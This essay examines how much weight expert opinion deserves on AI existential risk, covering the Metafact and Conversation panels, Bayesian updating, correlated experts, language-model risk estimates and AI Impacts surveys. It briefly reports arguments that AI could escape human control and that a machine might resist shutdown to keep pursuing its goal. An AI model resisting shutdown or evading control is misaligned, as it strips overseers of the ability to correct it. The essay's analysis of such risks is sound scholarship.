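# Is an expert's confidence that AI poses no existential threat informative when experts disagree?

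## What did the experts say when asked whether AI is an existential threat?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* distinguishes threats to the species from threats to individuals. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates, but experts disagree very widely about whether artificial intelligence (AI) belongs beside them. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, a figure that *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert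 reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one".

Most people cannot check the technical arguments behind such statements, so they rely on the experts who make them. They then have to decide how much one expert's confident statement, or a count of several, should change what they believe. This question is separate from whether AI is dangerous.

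### The Metafact panel

Eleven experts answered the question "Is AI an existential threat to humanity?" on the fact-checking website Metafact, and the news site ScienceAlert reported "an 82 percent consensus that it is not an existential threat". Ben McNeil, an oceanographer at UNSW Sydney, founded Metafact in 2018, and his stated aim was to extract "the expert consensus on any question" (McNeil, *Metafact.io*, 2019). Anyone can post a question. Academics choose a "likelihood rating" and explain their choice, and the site converts the ratings into a percentage that is supposed to show the strength of scientific consensus (Times Higher Education, *University-powered fact-checker aims to restore faith in science*, 2019).

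The 82 percent figure means that nine of eleven respondents answered "no". It is not the probability that humanity is safe. (Dorsey, in *Are AI Experts Worried About Its Threat to Humanity?*, cites a 2022 survey in which the same percentage of experts were concerned about highly advanced AI.) The individual ratings are more informative than the percentage. Alfred MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, went through them and left out one respondent whose field was only adjacent to AI. Of the other ten, six chose "unlikely", two "extremely unlikely", one "likely" and one "near certain". By subtraction, the respondent he left out must have been the ninth "no".

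ScienceAlert also reported the result inconsistently. Most of the nine experts had picked "unlikely", but the article opened by describing a consensus that AI "is not" a threat. It ended with the claim that AI "currently seems to be unlikely to become" one, which is close to the majority's answer but not the same.

The poll is older than some of its reposts suggest. Metafact launched in 2018, so no answer can be earlier than that. Roman Yampolskiy, the panellist who chose "near certain", drew on a preprint from August 2020 in his answer. ScienceAlert quotes that answer, so the 82 percent figure cannot be earlier than that month. Other panellists may have written well before then, because Metafact collects answers to a question over time. MacDonald, whose essay discusses the 2023 model GPT-4, places the panel "five years ago", which would fit a first batch of answers around 2018.

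### Why most of the panel said no

Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist who chose "extremely unlikely", gave two reasons. The first was that an AI takeover was impossible with existing technology or anything likely to appear in the next couple of decades, because advances at the time were in recognising patterns, not in planning or applying general knowledge. The second concerned motive and would apply even if researchers solved those problems. He argued that humans want to survive, and some want to dominate, because they evolved as social animals, whereas AI systems did not, and their makers would try to keep such drives from emerging. His answer does not address the usual reply from people who worry about AI, which is that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist a shutdown, since it cannot achieve its goal once it has stopped running.

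Fahlman wrote that nobody can rule out the threat forever and that AI researchers ought to think about it. He worried more about designer pathogens and nuclear weapons, and he expected terrorists with AI to do only localised damage. When MacDonald shared Fahlman's essay on a forum, a commenter pointed out that if pathogens and nuclear weapons are existential threats, Fahlman also has to show that AI will not make either of them much worse.

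Alan Bundy, who chose "unlikely", took his answer from an article he had published in February 2017, *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*. The article argues against the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will pass the human level and then keep rising rapidly. Bundy thought this idea wrongly treated intelligence as a single scale on which each species has its place. He preferred to think of it as a space with many dimensions, in which AI systems are excellent at one thing and useless at everything else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players alive, but neither could move a piece on a physical board. Bundy did not think general AI was impossible in principle, but he had seen too many cycles of hype to expect it soon.

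Bundy worried more about stupid machines that people trust too much. He argued that these could kill individuals but would not threaten humanity unless people gave them the authority to launch weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield of the 1980s, which would have had to react within seconds with no human in the loop. Earlier warning systems had raised false alarms over a rising moon and a flock of geese. Bundy's "no" therefore means that he doesn't expect superhuman machines to wipe out humanity any time soon, but he did think much simpler machines could do so if they controlled such weapons.

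Yingxu Wang, a professor of software and brain sciences at Calgary, chose "extremely unlikely" because of engineering safeguards. He wrote that professionally designed systems run on an operating layer that protects users and that the machines are not allowed to open or alter. He added that standards bodies were working on limits to what AI systems may do on their own. Matthew O'Brien, a robotics engineer at Georgia Tech, saw no sign that general AI was near, and he likewise expected thorough testing and redundant safety checks. These safeguards are what careful developers would use, so they are less reassuring about careless developers or about a system capable enough to get around them.

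George Montañez, another of the eight, thought that machines were a long way from generating goals contrary to their programming. ScienceAlert also quotes him as saying that AI in the hands of people who want to hurt others is a threat "that exists today". Ben Nye, who directs learning sciences at a University of Southern California institute, also feared malicious use, but he disagreed with Montañez and cast the one vote for "likely". News Every Hour's *Could artificial intelligence really wipe out humanity?* (2024) reprints his answer, in which he pointed to AI designed to kill or to destabilise nations, and to the accidental release of a weaponised, self-spreading program.

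### Why Yampolskiy said "near certain"

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that nobody can fully control a superintelligent system. He based part of his case on the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before spending resources on it, and he knew of no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling AI can be solved.

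Yampolskiy then described four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. An "aligned" car infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would do them good. The passenger decides less as the car gets better at looking after them. Yampolskiy concluded that people can have control or safety, but not both in full. He also argued against explicit control with a paradox, in which a machine ordered to "Disobey!" breaks the order whether it obeys or not.

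These arguments are too weak to support "near certain". The paradox shows that no agent, human or machine, can carry out one peculiar kind of order, but armies and offices function despite this limit. The trade-off between control and safety shows that control will be imperfect, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity will go extinct. Yampolskiy's own phrase was "an almost guaranteed event with the potential to cause an existential catastrophe". Such an event could be close to guaranteed even if the catastrophe itself is improbable.

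### The Conversation's panel of 2025

In October 2025 The Conversation, a website on which academics write for the public, asked five Australian academics whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no and two said yes. Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability, said no. He called current models brittle pattern-matchers whose gains are incremental and unsustainable, and said any existential risk would come from human decisions about how to build and use them. Niusha Shafiabady, who works on computational intelligence, also thought today's systems limited but said yes, because the leading models are rapidly becoming more general, which makes large-scale misuse more likely and may erode human control. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethicist, said no because he saw little evidence that a superintelligence capable of global devastation is coming soon, and he feared that talk of one distracts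 from present harms and from climate change. Sarah Vivienne Bentley, a research scientist at the Australian science agency CSIRO, said no because humans write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat comes from humans. Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of AI, also saw the danger as human but said yes, because governments that build AI into weapons and surveillance could start an arms race and even a world war.

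Bentley and Mirjalili disagree less than their votes suggest, because both expect the trouble to come from people. Bentley concluded that AI is therefore not the threat, while Mirjalili concluded that it is. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes two broad paths that experts generally worry about: humans weaponising very powerful AI, and humans losing control of it. The definition of existential risk covers both, since it doesn't depend on whether humans or machines cause the extinction. Several people who said no on these two panels were mainly rejecting the possibility that machines take over.

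### What a listener may conclude

Eight of ten AI specialists who answered on Metafact thought an existential threat unlikely or extremely unlikely, including most of the highly cited ones. MacDonald concluded that "doomsaying" runs counter to expert consensus, and he asked readers to remember this the next time a podcast guest warns of the apocalypse. His main target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who predicts that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. The panel's answers are some evidence against that prediction, since only one of the ten chose "near certain". But readers easily stretch the argument into the broader claim that the worry can be set aside because most experts say no.

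The broader argument leaves out the difference between a verdict, such as "yes" or "unlikely", and a probability. One verdict can cover a wide range of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in five can both honestly choose "unlikely", but a one-in-five chance is reason for alarm.

Two people who both put the risk at 5 percent can still give different answers, depending on how they read the question. One reader, commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, had been judging arguments for existential risk by whether they made catastrophe *likely*, and had often answered no. The reader then noticed that one of the arguments concerned a risk of only 5 percent. Shafiabady answered "yes", citing surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave about a 5 percent chance to an extinction-level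 outcome this century, which she called small but not negligible. On Metafact's scale, a respondent with the same estimate could have chosen "unlikely" and been counted in the 82 percent.

Experts' opinions can still be informative when they disagree, though some listeners assume that they cancel out. If two mechanics disagree about whether a car's brakes are failing, the owner has learned that there is reason to doubt the brakes, and she can ask what each mechanic looked at. One opinion may also be better founded than the other, for example if one mechanic took the wheel off while the other only listened from the pavement.

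Both shortcuts treat each answer as a vote of fixed worth, to be counted or discarded. They ignore whether the answer is informative, meaning that it gives the listener a reason to change how probable she thinks the claim is. An expert's "no" is informative if the expert would have been less likely to say it had the danger been real. A doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy may be sincere and right about most of them, but no patient learns anything from hearing it. The same is true of a forecaster who would predict catastrophe whatever the laboratories built. Sounding more certain would not make either of them more informative. The percentage of a panel who said no does not show how many of them would have said it even if the danger were real.

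## When should a confident "no" change a listener's mind?

How far an expert's "no" should move a listener depends on how often experts would say it if the risk were negligible and how often they would say it if the risk were substantial. The first frequency divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the listener multiplies her earlier odds that the risk is negligible rather than substantial by this ratio.

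Take a listener who is split 50:50 between "the risk is substantial" and "the risk is negligible". Suppose that experts say no 80 percent of the time if the risk is negligible and 50 percent of the time if it is substantial. These are invented numbers, as are those in every later version of the example. Fifty percent may look high for experts facing a real danger, but some would be thinking only of today's systems, and others would put the risk at 5 percent and call that a no. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6. One "no" therefore takes the listener from even odds to 1.6 to 1 in favour of "negligible", and her probability that the risk is substantial falls from 50 percent to about 38 percent. (This is not her probability of extinction, which would be lower, because a substantial risk may still never come about.)

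A "yes" would move her further than a "no". Experts say yes 20 percent of the time in the safe case and 50 percent in the dangerous one, so a yes is 2.5 times as likely if there is danger and would raise her probability of danger from 50 to 71 percent. One yes almost exactly cancels two noes. Counting the experts on each side misses this because it gives a no, which experts would mostly have said anyway, the same weight as the rarer yes.

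If experts would say "no" 80 percent of the time whether or not AI poses an existential threat, their "no" should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. If they would say it 80 percent of the time when there is no threat but only 5 percent of the time when there is one, a "no" is 16 times as likely when there is no threat. A single "no" would then lower a listener's estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 6 percent.

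A confident "no" deserves more weight than a plain "no" only if real danger would have made experts less confident. Suppose that 40 percent of experts would choose "extremely unlikely" if the risk were negligible, and 25 percent would if it were substantial. The ratio is again 1.6, so the stronger wording is no better evidence than a plain "no". If only 10 percent would choose it when the risk was substantial, the ratio would be 4, and the listener's probability of substantial risk would drop to 20 percent.

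In some fields a listener can find these frequencies. For example, testers can give a forensic examiner samples of known origin and count the mistakes. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) considers several forms of expert opinion, including a flat conclusion, and argues that such data strongly affect what a logical listener should make of each. Nobody has comparable data on extinction, because nobody has been able to check experts' judgements about many civilisations against which ones survived. The expert cannot supply the ratio either, because his certainty describes the evidence as he sees it, and the listener also has to allow for the chance that he has misjudged it.

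### Nine noes and two yeses

On Metafact, nine of eleven respondents said no. If the listener treats their answers as independent, she multiplies the ratios together, and individually weak evidence adds up to strong evidence. The nine noes give 1.6 to the ninth power, or about 69, and the two yeses each multiply that by 0.4. This leaves a ratio of about 11 in favour of "negligible", so her probability that the risk is substantial is about 8 percent.

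This multiplication is valid only if, once the truth is fixed, one expert's answer gives no clue to another's. Two good experts will often agree simply because both are right, which doesn't violate this condition. The condition fails if they also tend to be wrong together.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other. The two-to-one majority favours Beth and Chad's answer, unless the student saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case Chad's answer adds no evidence.

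Opinions can be dependent even if nobody copies anyone else. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one woman judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The woman says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because anyone who knew one of the millions' answers could have predicted the rest.

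AI researchers who learned from the same textbooks, and who judge the latest boom by how earlier booms ended, may be in a similar position even if they have never met. Scott Fahlman, one of the two panellists who chose "extremely unlikely", hinted at this in the answer that MacDonald reprints, where he wrote that all the real AI experts he knew, "with only two or three exceptions", seemed to share his view. This may be true, but a listener who counts it as support for Fahlman and then also counts his colleagues' answers is counting some people twice. Dependence is just as possible among people who expect catastrophe, many of whom have read the same few writers.

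Some philosophers think that an opinion still adds some evidence when it depends on someone else's. Barnett discusses Jennifer Lackey's objection that a person who relies on someone else may check the answer first. Suppose that Beth is right five times out of six on yes-or-no questions, and that Chad catches and corrects half of her mistakes. When they agree, the answer is 91 percent likely to be right, compared with 83 percent for Beth alone and 96 percent if Chad were equally good and had worked independently. Barnett accepts that checking adds weight, but says this is because it makes Chad only partly dependent on Beth. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, goes further and denies that non-independent opinions should always be discounted, though he agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. In practice, a listener to a panel needs to know how much checking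 the experts did, which a percentage doesn't reveal.

### The effective number of opinions

When experts are partly dependent, eleven opinions are worth something between one and eleven. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, worked out how much for the simple case in which all the experts are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. The effective number of opinions is

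n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between any two of them once the truth is fixed. If ρ is 0 they are independent and all n count. If ρ is 1 they are duplicates and count as one. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 even a thousand experts are worth less than two independent ones.

With ρ = 0.5, the eleven opinions count as 11/6, or about 1.8, independent opinions. A rough way to apply this is to shrink the evidence to one sixth of its strength. Because the ratios multiply, this means taking the sixth root of 11, which is about 1.5, and the listener ends at about 40 percent. A single "no" alone would have moved her slightly further. Even a unanimous "no" from an unlimited panel could take her no lower than 28 percent.

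| Correlation between experts (ρ) | Effective number of opinions | Probability left that the risk is substantial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 40% |

The value of ρ for AI experts on this question is unknown. Errors in human forecasting crowds typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to figures cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). AI researchers may be more alike than such a crowd, since they share a profession and no outcome has yet corrected any of them, but that is a guess. Most of the effect comes at low values of ρ anyway. A correlation of only 0.1 halves the effective size of the panel and nearly triples the probability that remains.

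Ignoring the dependence between experts can make a combined forecast less accurate. Kahn simulated groups of up to ten experts and compared several ways of combining their forecasts. When the experts were independent, the method that assumed independence worked as well as any other, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. In another of Kahn's examples, two experts put the chance of an event at 70 and 80 percent, and the listener starts at 50. If the experts are independent, their forecasts reinforce each other and she should move to 88 percent, above both of them, but she should move only to 76 if they are almost duplicates.

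The scaling is rough for two reasons. Kahn's formula applies to stated probabilities, but the panel gave verdicts. It also shrinks the noes and the yeses equally, although the experts on one side may be much less independent of one another. If all nine noes came from a single school of thought and counted as one, while the two yeses were independent, the combined ratio would favour danger and the listener would end at about 80 percent. If the yeses shared one source and the noes were independent, she would end below 4 percent.

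Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, suggests that updating on the evidence the experts used is a better aim for the listener than counting experts. If two experts read the same study, she then counts that study only once. She still has to judge how the experts' opinions are related before she can combine them, and asking what evidence each expert looked at is a good way to start.

### What 241 language models add

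Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of human writing. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 of them, from 33 developers, for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a 90 percent confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered, without web access, for a total of 3,330 queries.

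The models' median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The models' answers about the cause were also similar, with 88 percent giving loss of control over AI, out of four options. Answers from models released from March 2026 onwards were even more alike than those from older models.

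Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by the later training that developers use to make models behave as they want. He therefore doesn't treat the answers as strong evidence that the risk is near 10 percent, which they would be if each model were an independent expert. The question and its published answers may have been in the training data, and 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The models' median was twice the survey's, so they weren't simply repeating it, but they had plenty of other human estimates to draw on.

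Close agreement does not prove that models are dependent, because independent models would also agree if they were all accurate. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell these cases apart. Spiro tested three leading models from competing companies on 568 resolved forecasting questions, found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and described them as "a single oracle with noise". That correlation probably overstates the dependence that matters here, because two forecasters who both answer 50 percent to every question will have identical errors whether or not they share a source. If the correlation were 0.77 across all 241 of Kauk's models, they would be worth about 1.3 independent opinions under the formula.

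Models also fail together in other tests. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software packages. The number of positive votes varied about three times as much as it would have among independent voters, so the researchers concluded that the five models were worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations (ρ ≈ 0.52). The true number of independent evaluations is probably higher, because their method also counts agreement on correct answers as dependence.

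*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) avoids this problem by looking at wrong answers. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But someone without the answer key would not have known which model was best.

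Dependence can also be invisible from outside. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. This affects how to interpret Kauk's finding that expensive models, usually the more capable ones, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0 percent at the cheap end to 13.2 percent at the expensive end. Better models may estimate the risk more accurately, or they may have absorbed the same sources more thoroughly, and Kauk's data cannot separate these explanations.

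Even a reliable summary of opinions adds little for someone who already knows those opinions. Barnett imagines a student called Dawn who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. Dawn may be more reliable than any one of her friends, but her answer adds nothing for anyone who already knows all three of theirs. To the extent that the models summarise published human opinion, a listener who has already taken that opinion into account learns little from them, however many she asks.

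### What disagreement shows about confidence

Roman Yampolskiy, who chose "near certain" on Metafact, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes it is effectively zero. Suppose a hundred experts split evenly, with fifty putting the chance at 99 percent and fifty at 1 percent. Whatever happens, fifty of them will have given the true outcome a 1 percent chance. A listener who knows about the split learns nothing about who is right from how sure one of these experts sounds, because the experts on the other side sound equally sure.

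The camps need not be equal in size. If eighty experts are 99 percent sure of safety and twenty are 99 percent sure of doom, at least a fifth of them are badly wrong, though each sees only a 1 percent chance of being wrong. This applies to confident predictions of doom as much as to confident denials, but not to milder disagreements. If one expert puts the risk at 5 percent and another at 20, no outcome would show that either was badly wrong.

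Someone might reply that people can differ widely without making any mistake, because they know different things. Suppose a factory has two pipes and there are eleven equally likely situations. Both pipes are sound in nine of them, only the north pipe leaks in one, and only the south pipe leaks in one. One inspector can see only the north pipe, and the other can see only the south. If the north pipe leaks, the first inspector is certain of a leak, while the second sees a sound pipe and puts the chance of a leak at 10 percent. They differ by 90 percentage points, though neither has made a mistake.

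This can happen, but only so often. The inspectors disagree in two of the eleven situations (18 percent), and Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, proved that no arrangement can make such a disagreement more frequent. Their theorem covers two experts who start from the same assumptions and would reach the same conclusion if they shared all their information. For any δ below one half, the probability that their estimates differ by 1 − δ or more is at most 2δ/(1 + δ). For a gap of 98 points, such as 1 versus 99 percent, the limit is about 4 percent. If two experts chosen in advance are that far apart, they probably differ in their assumptions or reasoning, not only in what they have seen.

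The limit applies only to a pair of experts chosen in advance. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, extended the result to larger groups and found that the limit rises almost in proportion to the number of experts. With eleven experts, the chance that some pair differs by 98 points can be as high as 22 percent, and with 51 or more there is no limit. Yampolskiy and LeCun attract attention partly because their views are so extreme, so the gap between them proves little. A split between two large camps is harder to explain by private information, particularly when the main arguments on both sides have been public for years.

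In the factory example, the certain inspector is right because he has seen the leak. A listener could trust his confidence if she knew that inspectors become certain only when they see a leak. In general, she needs evidence that the more confident people she is listening to are more likely to be right, and that evidence has to come from outside the disagreement.

A track record could give a listener reason to trust one camp over the other. Suppose each camp gives a single collective answer, and the camp saying no has been right on 90 percent of comparable past questions, while the camp saying yes has been right on half. The first camp's answer then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of no, and the second camp's has a ratio of 1, which gives no evidence either way. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that AI poses an existential threat should lower her estimate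 to 10 percent. If the records were reversed, she should raise it to 90 percent. The camps are equally confident in both cases, so the change in her estimate comes from their track records.

Past forecasts can also help a listener judge how much to discount an expert's certainty. Kahn's model includes a calibration factor for experts whose probabilities are more extreme than their knowledge warrants. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 1 percent, but his record shows that he overstates his evidence by a factor of two on the logarithmic scale. The listener should then treat his odds of 99 to 1 against as about 10 to 1. If she began at 50 percent, she should move to about 9 percent rather than 1 percent. If his past confidence was unrelated to what happened, the factor is zero and she should stay at 50 percent.

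A listener can also choose between the camps by comparing their reasons, if she is able to judge them. She doesn't need training in computer science to see the gaps in Yampolskiy's argument about control and Fahlman's about survival instincts. Those gaps are a reason to discount both men's confidence, and she would have missed them if she had only counted the experts on each side.

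## How much do the answers depend on what was asked?

The calculations above treated every "no" as an answer to the same question, but the Metafact panellists had to interpret much of the question themselves. "Is AI an existential threat to humanity?" doesn't specify a date or whether a permanent loss of control counts as well as extinction. Researchers who run larger surveys usually describe the event and ask for a probability. This makes the answers easier to compare, but they still vary with the wording, in one case by as much as they varied from one survey to the next.

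### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Her main question about risk, which Kauk later put to language models, is about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In another question, she defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist one day and divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

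| Survey | Respondents | Median probability of extinction or similar | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | at least 5% | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 risk figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and is the median for "extremely bad" outcomes on the five-way question. For 2022, the table gives the lower bound from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and published accounts differ by a year on the HLMI date.

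AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, has the newest answers, which date from December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports the main figures. The median answer to the main question was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

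The median doubled in a year, from 5 to 10 percent, but opinion probably moved much less. People favour round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few respondents change their minds. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10 percent was already between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the version of the question. On the main question it must have been below half, because the median was 5. A year later it had reached half. The mean can't jump like this, and it rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Some news reports confused the two averages. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 2023 figure of 5 percent the "mean prediction", although the mean was more than three times as high.

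### Asking researchers what worries them most

A survey from University College London seems to contradict these results. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers. When asked in an open question what worried them most, only about 3 percent of 3,718 respondents named existential risk. The article's headline includes the conclusion "Our survey suggests not".

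The two surveys are compatible because they measured different things. A homeowner asked what worries her most about her house will probably mention the damp, but she still insures the house against fire. Similarly, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may name deepfakes as her main worry about AI, because they already exist and she is sure they will get worse.

The 2024 AI Impacts respondents answered both kinds of question. About half of them gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10 percent. But when they rated a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 percent called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, 77 percent said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46 percent said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL figure is therefore no evidence that the other 97 percent of researchers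 think the risk negligible, and the AI Impacts figures don't show that half the field is preoccupied with extinction.

Researchers can also expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a real chance of disaster. On the five-way question in 2016, the median probabilities were 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 percent for "on balance good", 10 percent for "on balance bad" and 5 percent for "extremely bad". An expert with these views may call herself an optimist about AI.

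Answers to policy questions are even harder to translate into a probability, since one researcher might support a slowdown because they see a 30 percent chance of extinction and another because they worry about jobs. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 percent chose a slower pace and 29 percent the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a small majority in the poll might be a minority in the field.

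### Extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

The main AI Impacts question combines human extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. A researcher who gives 2 percent to the first outcome and 8 percent to the second would answer 10 percent. If a journalist asked her whether AI will kill everyone, she could reply "almost certainly not". The published medians don't show how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes, so reporting them as the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" overstates the result.

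Some people may not regard disempowerment as bad. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey*, an essay about the 2023 results, suggested this as one way that answers to different questions could be consistent. Such a respondent would count disempowerment when answering the main question but not when estimating the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes. This might explain a little of why, in 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, while 41 to 51 percent gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment.

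Comparing polls is a poor way to measure the effect of wording, because the respondents differ too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard that adapted the main AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event fell in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, but their respondents had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk. Nobody can tell from the two results how much each difference contributed.

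AI Impacts avoids this problem by assigning versions of its question at random. In 2023, about half the respondents received the main version, with no time limit. About a quarter received one limited to the next hundred years, and the rest received one about human inability to control advanced AI systems. The medians were 5, 5 and 10 percent, respectively.

The 10 percent is odd because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, and it can't be more probable than all of them together. A likely explanation is that describing a route to disaster makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more probable. Psychologists have found this effect in many other settings. People's tendency to choose round numbers makes the gap look larger than it is. Even so, a few words about the cause changed the median as much as the year between the 2023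 and 2024 surveys did.

The time limit had no effect on the median. One possible explanation is that respondents thought about the limit carefully and expect most of the danger to fall within a century. The reader who commented on the essay thought it far-fetched that much of the danger would come later. Another is that respondents paid little attention to the limit. Each person saw only one version, so we can't tell from their answers which explanation is right.

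### How large a catastrophe, and how soon

Dates matter much more when the period is short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. AI experts on the panel estimated the probability that, within five years, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. They gave one estimate for a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and another for a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

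| Catastrophe occurs by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who accepts the figures for rapid progress could dismiss the danger when asked about 2030 and call it serious when asked about the century, without changing her view of AI.

The answers depend even more on the size of the disaster than on the date. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 percent. Superforecasters, who are generalists selected by researchers for their accuracy on short-range questions, gave a median of 70 percent. For the larger catastrophe by the same date, the median expert gave between 1 and 5 percent, depending on the pace of progress.

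Surveys can use the same word for very different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" between 2025 and 2030 if society carried on as usual. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even if people took practical steps to reduce them, including cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The institute's median expert gave 1 percent or less for the same period, but that was the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people. The 2026 paper's threshold was, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an outcome could count as catastrophic without anyone dying.

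Neither threshold matches the definition of existential risk. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and it could permanently lose control of its future without anyone dying. The institute's 2 and 10 percent therefore estimate a different quantity from the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

### What pace of progress the expert assumes

The institute's two scenarios also show how experts can disagree about the total risk while agreeing about the risk in each scenario. Suppose two experts both accept the institute's figures for 2100, which are 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, and assume for simplicity that these are the only possibilities. If the first expert thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance, her overall estimate is 2.8 percent. If the second thinks it has an 80 percent chance, his is 8.4 percent. They might argue about whether AI is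 safe without noticing that they disagree only about how fast it will improve.

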